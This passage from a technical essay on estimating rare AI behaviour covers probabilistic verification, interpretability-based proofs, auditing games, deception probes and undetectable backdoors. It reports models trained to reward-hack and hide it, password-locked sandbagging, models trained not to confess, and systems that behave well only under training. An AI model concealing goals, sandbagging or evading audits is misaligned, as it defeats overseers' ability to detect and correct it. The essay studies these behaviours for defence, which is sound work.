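2. If the whole range counts as the target behaviour, mark the region "yes". If none of it does, mark the region "no". Otherwise leave it undecided.
3. Add up the probabilities of the "yes" regions to get the lower limit. Subtract the probabilities of the "no" regions from one to get the upper limit.
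4. Split the most probable undecided regions and repeat.

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(2x − 1), x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the target behaviour is y above 0.6. This happens when x is above 0.8, so the true probability is 0.2. Over the whole input range, y can be anything from 0 to 1, so these bounds don't settle whether y is above 0.6. After a split at 0.5, y is always zero in the lower half, so that half is a "no". The table shows the next two splits.

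| Latest split | "No" | Undecided | "Yes" | Limits on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 0 to 1 | — | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | — | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | — | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.875 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.125 to 0.25 |

Each split halves the gap between the limits, and after 20 splits the gap is about one in a million.

The verdict on a region does not depend on how often inputs fall in it. If x later turns out to be twice as likely to fall in the upper half as the lower, the analyst can keep the verdicts in the last row and add up the new probabilities. The limits become 0.167 and 0.333, and the true value is 0.267. The analyst must be able to calculate the probability of each region, which is easy for boxes when the inputs are independent. Boetius and colleagues also handle some kinds of dependence.

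The number of undecided regions can grow enormously with the number of inputs. Suppose the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a flat surface across the whole input space, and the verifier cuts the space into boxes with sides of 1/100. About 100 boxes touch the boundary with two inputs, about 100 million with five, and about 10¹⁵⁶⁶ with the 784 pixels of a small image. In each case about 1 per cent of the space is still undecided. To prove an upper limit of one in a million, the verifier would have to get the total probability of the undecided regions below that, so it would need far smaller boxes along such a boundary. The exception is a behaviour so far from occurring that the verifier can mark every region "no", which proves that the probability is zero.

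### Results so far

Boetius and colleagues' program was much faster than its predecessors. It averaged 21 seconds on questions about how one ACAS Xu network responds to small changes in two of its inputs. The probabilistic symbolic analysis by Converse, Filieri and colleagues had taken 33 minutes on better hardware.

They also tested a fairness property on networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The property requires the rate of positive predictions for a disadvantaged group to be at least a set fraction, commonly 80 per cent, of the rate for the advantaged group. For networks with a single layer of ten units and up to seven inputs, the program took under 30 minutes to determine whether the property held. With eight inputs, it exceeded the one-hour limit.

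Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the splits more carefully, by running the network on sample inputs and using those close to the boundary to decide where to split. CROWN then checks every region, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but cannot make the limits wrong. On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the limits were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after one to six and a half minutes. For one network they proved that the chance of unsafe advice was at most 1.5 per cent. About 200 test runs with no unsafe advice would support the same limit at 95 per cent confidence.

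Li and colleagues report that a basic form of branch and bound failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine. That version always splits a region along its longest side, but Boetius and colleagues' program uses a more sophisticated rule to choose its splits. On a controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units, the new method's gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of inputs is still a problem in the worst case.

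Wang and Tsiotras split on the network's units rather than the input space, treating separately the case in which a unit is on and the case in which it is off. This suits images, which have many inputs. They added slight random noise to correctly classified images and asked whether the classification would stay the same with a probability of at least 95 per cent. On a handwritten-digit network with ten layers of 256 units, their method resolved 97 per cent of these questions within two minutes each, compared with 17 per cent for Boetius and colleagues' program. With ten layers of 1,024 units, or about 10 million weights, it resolved 57 per cent. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, splitting the input space worked better, resolving 92 per cent of questions compared with 48 per cent for splitting on units.

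Splitting on units produces regions that are not boxes, so their probabilities are hard to calculate, and Wang and Tsiotras estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling. Their theorem describes a sound method, but because of the sampling, their reported answers hold only with a statistical confidence, usually above 99.99 per cent. Each answer also covers only noise around a single image, and bounding the failure rate over all images would require far more work.

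*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that bounds the whole distribution of a network's output, with bounds that provably converge to the true distribution. The researchers leave larger networks to future work.

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, March 2026) applies a technique from program analysis to a fairly large network, a digit classifier with 887,530 weights, but gives no sound bound. Classical abstract interpretation replaces a set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains all of them, as interval arithmetic does. The probabilistic version divides the values into cells, tracks the probability of each cell through the network, and treats every point in a cell as equally likely.

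This last step can make the result wrong. Suppose two whole numbers between −3 and 3 are added, and the analyst records only whether each is negative, zero or positive. If the first is negative and the second positive, three of the nine possible pairs have a positive sum, so the method puts the probability of a positive sum at one third. But if the inputs are always −3 and 1, the true probability is zero. Zhang and Wiklicky describe the result as an average case, which, unlike a worst-case analysis, is "not safe".

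One study of a digit classifier divided each image into 16 blocks of 49 pixels and treated every block as entirely dark or entirely bright. This reduced the 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images to 65,536, few enough to run them all through the network. The results showed, for example, that a bright top-left corner makes the network more likely to answer "3". However, few real digits look like 16 uniform blocks, and the study reports no running times or bounds on a probability. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) proposes replacing the grid with fitted distributions or clusters of points.

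### How hard the problem is in theory

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying that a ReLU network never produces a given kind of output is NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding the exact probability is thought to be harder still. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof by Marzari and colleagues that counting the inputs that break a rule is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Calculating a probability over an arbitrary input distribution is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as that counting problem.

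Approximating the probability can be easy or hard, depending on whether the estimate must be within a fixed number of percentage points or within a fixed factor of the true value. For any network, about 10,000 random runs give the probability to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. But a fast algorithm that always came within a factor of ten would also show whether the probability was zero, and deciding that is NP-hard. Estimating the probability of rare behaviour requires this second kind of accuracy.

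These results are about the worst networks anyone could construct, such as one designed to encode a difficult logical puzzle, so they don't imply that a particular trained network is hard to analyse. When Boetius and colleagues varied the size of their census networks from 10 units to 10,000, the running time hardly changed, perhaps because the larger networks had learned boundaries that were no more complicated. But the extra size brought no benefit, so the result may not hold for tasks that need a large network.

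### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier like CROWN treats every network the same way. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ask whether someone who understands how a particular network works can prove more with less computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement.

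Their networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 weights and a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The researchers trained 151 of them with different seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The networks solve the task by giving larger numbers more weight in this average, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copying whichever number gets the most.

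There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by running them all. A shorter proof relies on the order of the numbers hardly mattering. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses the network's structure to draw conclusions about the rest. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace tables of weights with simpler approximations. The table shows the average results.

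| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Also simplify two parts of the network | 2 million | 61.0% | 39.0% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The loss is much greater for someone interested in failures, because the proof's upper bound on the failure rate is about 60 times the true rate. The third proof's bound is about 370 times the true rate.

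Much of the loss comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the parts of the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. In practice this noise can be harmless. When the researchers deleted one such part, which responds to the positions of the numbers, average accuracy was 99.93 per cent. But someone writing a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors unless they can show how the errors actually combine.

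Suppose 1,000 small errors of 0.001, each positive or negative, affect the gap between the right answer and its nearest rival. If the signs are independent, the errors typically add up to about 0.03. In the worst case they add up to 1. With independent signs and a gap of 0.5, the errors would practically never make the network fail, but a proof based on the worst case could not rule failure out. An analyst who presumes independence, as ARC does, would get a sensible estimate here but no guarantee. In a network with several components, the worst-case errors from one become inputs to the next and can grow until the bound is useless. One of the variants Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent.

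Later work applied the method to harder mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes addition on a clock face. Where the researchers understood the network, they proved tight limits on its accuracy in much less time than it would take to run every input. For some other networks they couldn't prove anything useful, which led them to discover that their explanation was incomplete. However, a poor limit is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever turned the explanation into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic at some step.

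Some researchers value compact proofs mainly as a test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using the method on larger models is that people have so far written the proofs by hand. The paper explores whether proofs could instead be built using a crosscoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features.

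Another way to make proof easier is to prove a weaker claim. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from an observation about one input to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They then prove statements about all sufficiently similar inputs, for example that the same tokens still receive the most attention. Such a proof can show that an observed mechanism isn't specific to one input. To bound a probability over all inputs, however, an analyst would need proofs about the behaviour itself, not just the attention, and the sets of similar inputs they apply to would have to cover most of the input distribution.

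### Properties that nobody can yet write down

Every proof described so far concerns a property that a computer can check, such as whether y is above 0.6 or whether the output is the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues say their method can cover any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". Most of the behaviours people fear from advanced AI have no such specification.

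A precise definition of fairness can fail to capture it, so a verifier could prove that a network meets the definition without showing that the network is fair. One such definition requires a network to treat two people identically if they differ only in a protected attribute such as sex. Boetius and colleagues object that any network satisfies this if its developer withholds the attribute from it, although doing so may not make its decisions fair and can even make them worse.

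"Never deceives a user" is much harder to define. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that the last train leaves at nine. The truth of that statement depends on the timetable, which is in neither the weights nor the conversation. If the statement is false, the chatbot may have deceived the user or made a mistake, depending on what information it had and why it gave that answer. Whether it counts as deception also depends on what the user already believed and whether they had asked for a story.

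A developer might instead try to prove that the chatbot never makes a false statement. The proof would require a formal record of every relevant fact. The rule would also forbid honest mistakes and fiction, yet the chatbot could still mislead people with selected true statements. The developer could also try to prove that the chatbot never contradicts its own beliefs, but this requires a formula that identifies beliefs in the activations, and no such formula is generally accepted.

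The remaining option is to let a second network judge whether an answer is deceptive. This makes the property precise, because the detector is a program, and in principle someone could prove a limit on how often it flags an answer. But a chatbot could meet any such limit and still deceive, if the detector missed all its deceptions. An analyst could allow for missed deceptions by dividing the limit by the detector's recall, but the recall would have to be estimated from tests on examples, so the final limit would no longer be proven.

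## What does an audit that finds nothing say about hidden behaviour?

Nobody can yet write "never deceives a user" as a formula, so a developer who worries about deception has to look for it. In an audit, people or AI agents question a trained network, examine its activations and sometimes search its training data for signs of a tendency they haven't been told about. If they find nothing, the developer's confidence should depend largely on the audit's detection power, the probability that it finds a behaviour that is present. Researchers measure detection power by planting a behaviour in a network and asking auditors to identify it.

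### Auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Three successes in four attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval for detection power of 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams examined the same model, so we can't tell how they would have done with a different behaviour.

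People who have learned a model's hidden behaviour can't play the same auditing game again, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 different behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

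The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method taught a model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. They trained one model for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two concealment methods, which gave 56 models.

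The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
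|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Shifting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three most successful tools were no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it. Other tools misled the agent. For example, when the researchers shifted a model's activations towards honesty, its answers often described faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

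How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training, compared with 22.2 per cent on models that had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The best tool reached 86.6 per cent on the easier group, but no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on the harder one.

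White-box tools raised the average on the easier group from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger concealment training. Access to the internals of those models did not make up for the concealment, though the agent's limited skill may be part of the reason. For instance, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A tool that breaks activations down into simpler features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions and missed the cheating.

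### What happens when some models are harmless

All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Marks and colleagues didn't set out to test this either.

The UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators tested whether auditors could detect hidden behaviour, with discouraging results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during tests. This could make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared two models that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless ones. It could also add distracting habits to any of the five models, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 hours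 of working time to decide which models were sandbagging.

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models, so the only model they didn't flag was hiding something. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and the ability to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

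Taylor and colleagues say that they had too few models (ten, including five from a practice game) and too few auditing teams (one) to estimate detection rates. The game does show that auditors can be very suspicious of a harmless model designed to look suspicious. False alarms may be less common with models that nobody has designed to confuse auditors.

### From detection rates to a credence

Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, and 100 of them contain a hidden behaviour. An audit with a detection power of 80 per cent finds 80 of the 100 and misses 20. If it also raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless models, it clears 810 of the other 900. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 contain the behaviour, or 2.4 per cent. With a detection power of only 20 per cent, 80 of the 890 models that pass contain it, or 9.0 per cent.

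The same arithmetic applies to a single model and an auditor's credence. If the credence before the audit is π, the detection power is d and the false-alarm rate is f, Bayes' rule gives the credence after a clean audit as

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The table shows the results for different priors, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent throughout.

| Credence before the audit | After, with 20% power | With 50% power | With 80% power | With 99% power |
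|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.56% | 0.22% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 5.8% | 2.4% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 47% | 36% | 18% | 1.1% |

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If an audit with 80 per cent power finds nothing, that estimate falls to 18 per cent, which is still higher than the estimate of someone who started at 10 per cent and did no audit. Two people can therefore agree on everything about an audit and still disagree about whether to release the model, because they started with different estimates.

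False alarms also weaken a clean result, because they make harmless models less likely to pass. With a power of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent, a clean audit lowers the credence only from 10 to 4.3 per cent. If the false-alarm rate equals the power, the audit's result does not change the credence.

We can use the success rates in *AuditBench* for d if we assume a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. An audit that found nothing would then lower a credence of 10 per cent to 1.6 per cent at the best tool's success rate on the easier models (86.6 per cent), but only to 8.8 per cent at the average rate on the harder ones (22.2 per cent). These success rates may overstate the agent's ability, because a real auditor who made ten guesses about every model would have to work out which, if any, were true.

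An audit can't easily make a credence very small. To lower it from 10 per cent to one in a million, an audit would have to miss fewer than about 8 in a million hidden behaviours. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to find all of some 370,000 planted behaviours to show this. If she found all 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* every time, she would have shown, at 95 per cent confidence, only that she misses fewer than about 19 per cent of such behaviours, assuming the 14 are a random sample of the behaviours that worry her. With a miss rate of 19 per cent, a clean audit would lower a credence of 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

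The result is still only a credence that the behaviour exists, not the frequency p with which it would appear.

### Why a second audit may add little

If two audits each have a power of 80 per cent and their mistakes are independent, both will miss a hidden behaviour 4 per cent of the time. Two clean results would then lower a credence of 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if the second audit makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the credence stays at the 2.4 per cent reached after the first.

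The results in *AuditBench* suggest that shared blind spots are a serious problem. Using chat alone, the agent recognised a model that puts animal welfare ahead of its users' requests in 60 of 64 runs, but it recognised one of the models that argue against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If a hidden behaviour is equally likely to be as easy to find as the first or as hard to find as the second, the average power of one run is 50 per cent. The table compares repeated runs with independent audits, assuming for simplicity that there are no false alarms and that the credence starts at 10 per cent.

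| Clean audits | Credence if mistakes are independent | Credence if the same agent repeats the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.8% |

Ten clean runs by the same agent give slightly less evidence than two independent audits. Even after one clean run, a hidden behaviour is 15 times as likely to be hard to find as easy, so almost all the remaining credence is in the hard behaviours. The sensible next step is to try a different tool. Three of the other tools found the opposition to regulation in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, and one of these reads activations, although white-box tools did poorly on average. Petri also complemented ordinary chat. It raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 on a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, but lowered the number from 60 to 37 on animal welfare.

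### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

All these detection rates come from behaviours that someone planted. Developers usually worry about tendencies that arise in ordinary training, and nobody has a collection of those with known answers. The rates may therefore be higher or lower than the rates at which audits detect such tendencies.

There are good reasons to think they are too high. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the differences between their activations. When they translated the average difference into words, it often revealed the training subject. For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking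 produced words such as "culinary". An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a similar weakness in the weights. The changes from the extra training are so concentrated that an analyst can isolate a planted behaviour by keeping only their strongest direction. A tendency that developed gradually over a long and varied training run might have no such signature, and it would be harder to find a suitable earlier version for comparison. Minder and colleagues could mostly remove the traces by mixing ordinary text into the extra training, which suggests the traces come from the narrowness of that training. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may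 be easier to audit than ones in which a bad tendency emerged more diffusely.

On the other hand, a planted behaviour can be unusually well hidden. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, and a model that develops a tendency naturally may never get such training. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to hide its abilities might write down its reasons first, and an auditor could read them. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model might instead adapt to the audit and resist it, which would make it harder to catch.

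There is also some evidence that methods for finding planted behaviours can help to find natural ones. From 2019, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a large programme on finding hidden triggers in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes "natural" triggers that nobody had planted. For example, if an image network's training pictures always show cows on grass, it may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Some of the programme's methods helped to find natural triggers. But methods that worked on one kind of network often failed on another, and statistical analysis of the weights became much less effective on large models. If detection rates don't carry over from image networks to language models, it would be surprising if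 they carried over exactly from planted behaviours to natural ones.

How researchers train the planted model can even affect whether the measured detection rate is too high or too low. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) find that the extra training often damages a model's general abilities, and that this damage can hide the behaviour. They compared two models that each showed the same false beliefs about baking 71 per cent of the time. One chatted normally and the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words, produced relevant words more often for the model that chatted normally. Across 19 models, the tool's success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge test. For this tool, detection rates from badly damaged models may therefore be too low, whereas the traces that Minder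 and colleagues found would make rates too high.

We can treat this doubt as uncertainty about d. Suppose an auditor thinks the power against natural behaviours is equally likely to be 80 or 20 per cent. For one audit, she can use the average, 50 per cent, which gives 5.8 per cent in the earlier table. For two audits, she can't square the average chance of a miss, because if the power is 20 per cent, both audits are weak. The chance that both miss is (0.2² + 0.8²)/2, or 34 per cent instead of 25. Not knowing whether the rates carry over has the same effect as a shared blind spot, and more audits of the same kind won't remove it.

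### What probes add

A probe is a small classifier applied to a network's activations. It usually multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To build a deception probe, researchers collect activations from answers they have labelled honest or deceptive and choose the numbers that best separate the two groups.

A probe might detect deception in an answer that looks innocent. In Taylor and colleagues' game, probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, and did much better than reading the transcripts. But they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust them. A Bayesian calculation can treat a probe as another audit, with its own detection power and false-alarm rate. A probe is most useful if its mistakes differ from those of the people asking the questions.

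Researchers often report a probe's accuracy, the share of examples in a test set that it labels correctly. Accuracy is informative only if the test set's own labels are right, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, ones they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. Researchers can easily label an answer from a model that has been told to lie, but the model's activations may be different when it deceives someone on its own initiative. The three researchers consider several ways around the problem and find them valuable but insufficient.

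Even with perfect labels, a probe's score isn't the probability that an answer is deceptive in ordinary use. If deception is much rarer in ordinary use than in the test set, most of the answers the probe flags may be false alarms, as with detectors of harmful answers.

Forecasting future behaviour is harder still, because a probe reads only the activations for the inputs tested. If a network contains a branch that stays inactive until 2032, the activations on today's inputs may show no sign of what the branch will do. Even a probe that was right about every answer in the test set would not measure how often the inputs that activate the branch will occur. To estimate the probability of the behaviour, the auditor would need inputs from the distribution the network will encounter, or an argument about the mechanism.

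### Behaviours that no audit can find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently detect certain planted backdoors, even with the complete weights and training data. If an adversary could have planted one of these, a clean audit should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability that the network has a backdoor.

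This result doesn't cover every way of planting a backdoor. In the single-author preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a network only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the network to recognise the triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. But the theorem covers only reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, because the defender needs examples of triggers and an auditor who has found nothing doesn't have any.

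ARC has studied an easier task, in which the defender sees a particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. A monitor could do this while the network is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function from some class of functions.
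2. Chance picks the trigger from the input distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and test it on other inputs. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily make the two cases indistinguishable.

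If the defender has unlimited computing time, its ability to detect a backdoor depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is above a cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for a single number, but no cutoff gives yes for 3 and no for 5. If the VC dimension is v and the backdoor affects a fraction ε of inputs, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to vε, up to the one half that comes from guessing. With a VC dimension of a million, a backdoor that affects one input in 10 billion is almost always detectable, while one that affects an input in 1,000 may not be.

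So a rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game, whereas in ordinary testing it is harder. The defender uses the function she received to label a small random sample of inputs, which will probably miss the few inputs where the attacker changed the answer. She learns a new function in the same class from this sample and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. She repeats this many times and flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the received function's answer. When the backdoor is rarer, she can use larger samples that still probably miss it, so her predictions are better.

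This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists whenever a computer can learn the class quickly. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast method does appreciably better than guessing for the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size. That class includes programs that someone has deliberately scrambled, as in the worst case ARC worries about for trained networks.

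Some classes of function lie in between, and for these defence is faster than learning. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one in a million of them to leaves 30 or more steps down. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long path, so the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspicious input and see how deep it goes. She doesn't need to learn from other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer.

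For more complicated functions, looking for unusual activity may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. With 30 yes-or-no variables, that is about one input in a billion. But every step of the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no single step looks unusual on the input that triggers the backdoor. The backdoor becomes obvious only if someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form. A probe or monitor that checks whether each part of a network behaves normally could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

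ARC studied backdoors as a model of an AI system that cooperates in training and stops when it no longer sees signs of training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the comparison fails in an important respect, because such a system's trigger isn't chosen at random. The bad behaviour comes from the same architecture and training data that the defender would use to learn a fresh function, so that function might have the same flaw. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might find the part of the network that detects training, and for auditors who can follow the whole training process. But they had few examples of mechanistic defences, and a decision tree is far easier to read than a language model.

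## Does an estimate made before release hold afterwards?

An estimate of p applies to one network, one input distribution and one definition of the target behaviour. An estimate that was correct at release can stop applying afterwards, because users send different inputs and the developer may retrain the network, connect it to new tools or run thousands of copies. A system that behaves well only while it detects signs of training is an extreme case of this problem.

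### When some inputs become more common

Let D be the input distribution behind the estimate, and D′ the one the network meets in use. If no input is more than R times as common under D′ as under D, the new probability p′ is at most R times the old one. To see why, let f(x) be the probability of the target behaviour on input x. Then

p′ = Σ D′(x) f(x) ≤ Σ R D(x) f(x) = Rp.

If p is 10⁻⁸ and R is 10,000, p′ is at most 10⁻⁴. In a billion uses, the expected number of failures could rise from 10 to 100,000. This worst case happens only if all the failing inputs become 10,000 times as common, so the actual rise will usually be smaller.

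R can be large even when the change looks small. If each token in a 100-token prompt becomes 10 per cent more likely, and the tokens are independent, the whole prompt becomes about 14,000 (1.1¹⁰⁰) times as likely.

Hilton wants to estimate probabilities that seem too small to matter mainly because they can limit how likely a network is to misbehave after release. His imaginary network misbehaves from 2032. Testers can't write a convincing newspaper from that year, but they could randomise the details they don't know, such as the president's name, and hope that some versions look right. If one version in a million does, and the overall probability of misbehaviour is 10⁻¹², then the probability of misbehaviour on a convincing version is at most 10⁻¹² ÷ 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. An overall probability of 10⁻⁶ would not be low enough, because the network could then misbehave on every convincing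 version.

An audience member asked Hilton why the probability on an ordinary distribution should be representative of the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has much the same problem, since developers have to think of plausible situations before they can train against them.

### New inputs and deliberate search

The bound does not apply to inputs that had zero probability under D, because no finite R covers them. If a fraction η of the inputs in use are new in this sense, the best general limit is Rp + η. With the figures above and one new input in 1,000, the limit rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, and nearly all of it comes from inputs the estimate gives no information about.

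It also fails when someone searches for an input that triggers the behaviour. If one input in 100 million triggers it, a person trying inputs at random would need about 100 million attempts, but an attacker who can tell which attempts come close may need far fewer. Once the attacker has found a reliable trigger, the probability of the behaviour is close to one for anyone who uses that input. R is then one divided by the input's original probability, and this number is usually so large that the bound exceeds one.

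Eshra and colleagues, whose own estimates varied with the prompt distribution, point out that automated searches for failures don't estimate a probability at all. Testers who search for failures therefore tend to report how much effort it took to find them. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) states that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, though every system tested could still be bypassed. The increase in effort doesn't imply that the probability of failure fell by the same factor.

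### Changes to the network and its tools

Suppose a developer estimates the probability p that a network shows some behaviour, then trains the network further. If the training changes whether the network shows the behaviour on at most a fraction δ of inputs, the new probability is at most p + δ. If the developer compares the old and new networks on 10,000 random inputs and finds no difference, the rule of three gives an upper limit on δ of about 0.0003, with 95% confidence. The upper limit on the new probability is then also about 0.0003, even if the old estimate was 10⁻⁸.

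An estimate is especially likely to stop holding if the behaviour is rare only because the network isn't capable of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could take control of part of a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. The models had instructions to break in, their safeguards were off and no human defenders responded, so the test measured their ability rather than their inclination to attack. Still, anyone who had based an estimate on Sol's failures would have had to discard it at the next release.

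New tools and permissions can make the same output more harmful. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, evaluators had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Commands that would have been harmless in the simulation affected real systems. Auditors have to redo an estimate made in a closed environment when the neural network gets access to email, money or other people's computers.

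### Small probabilities over a long task

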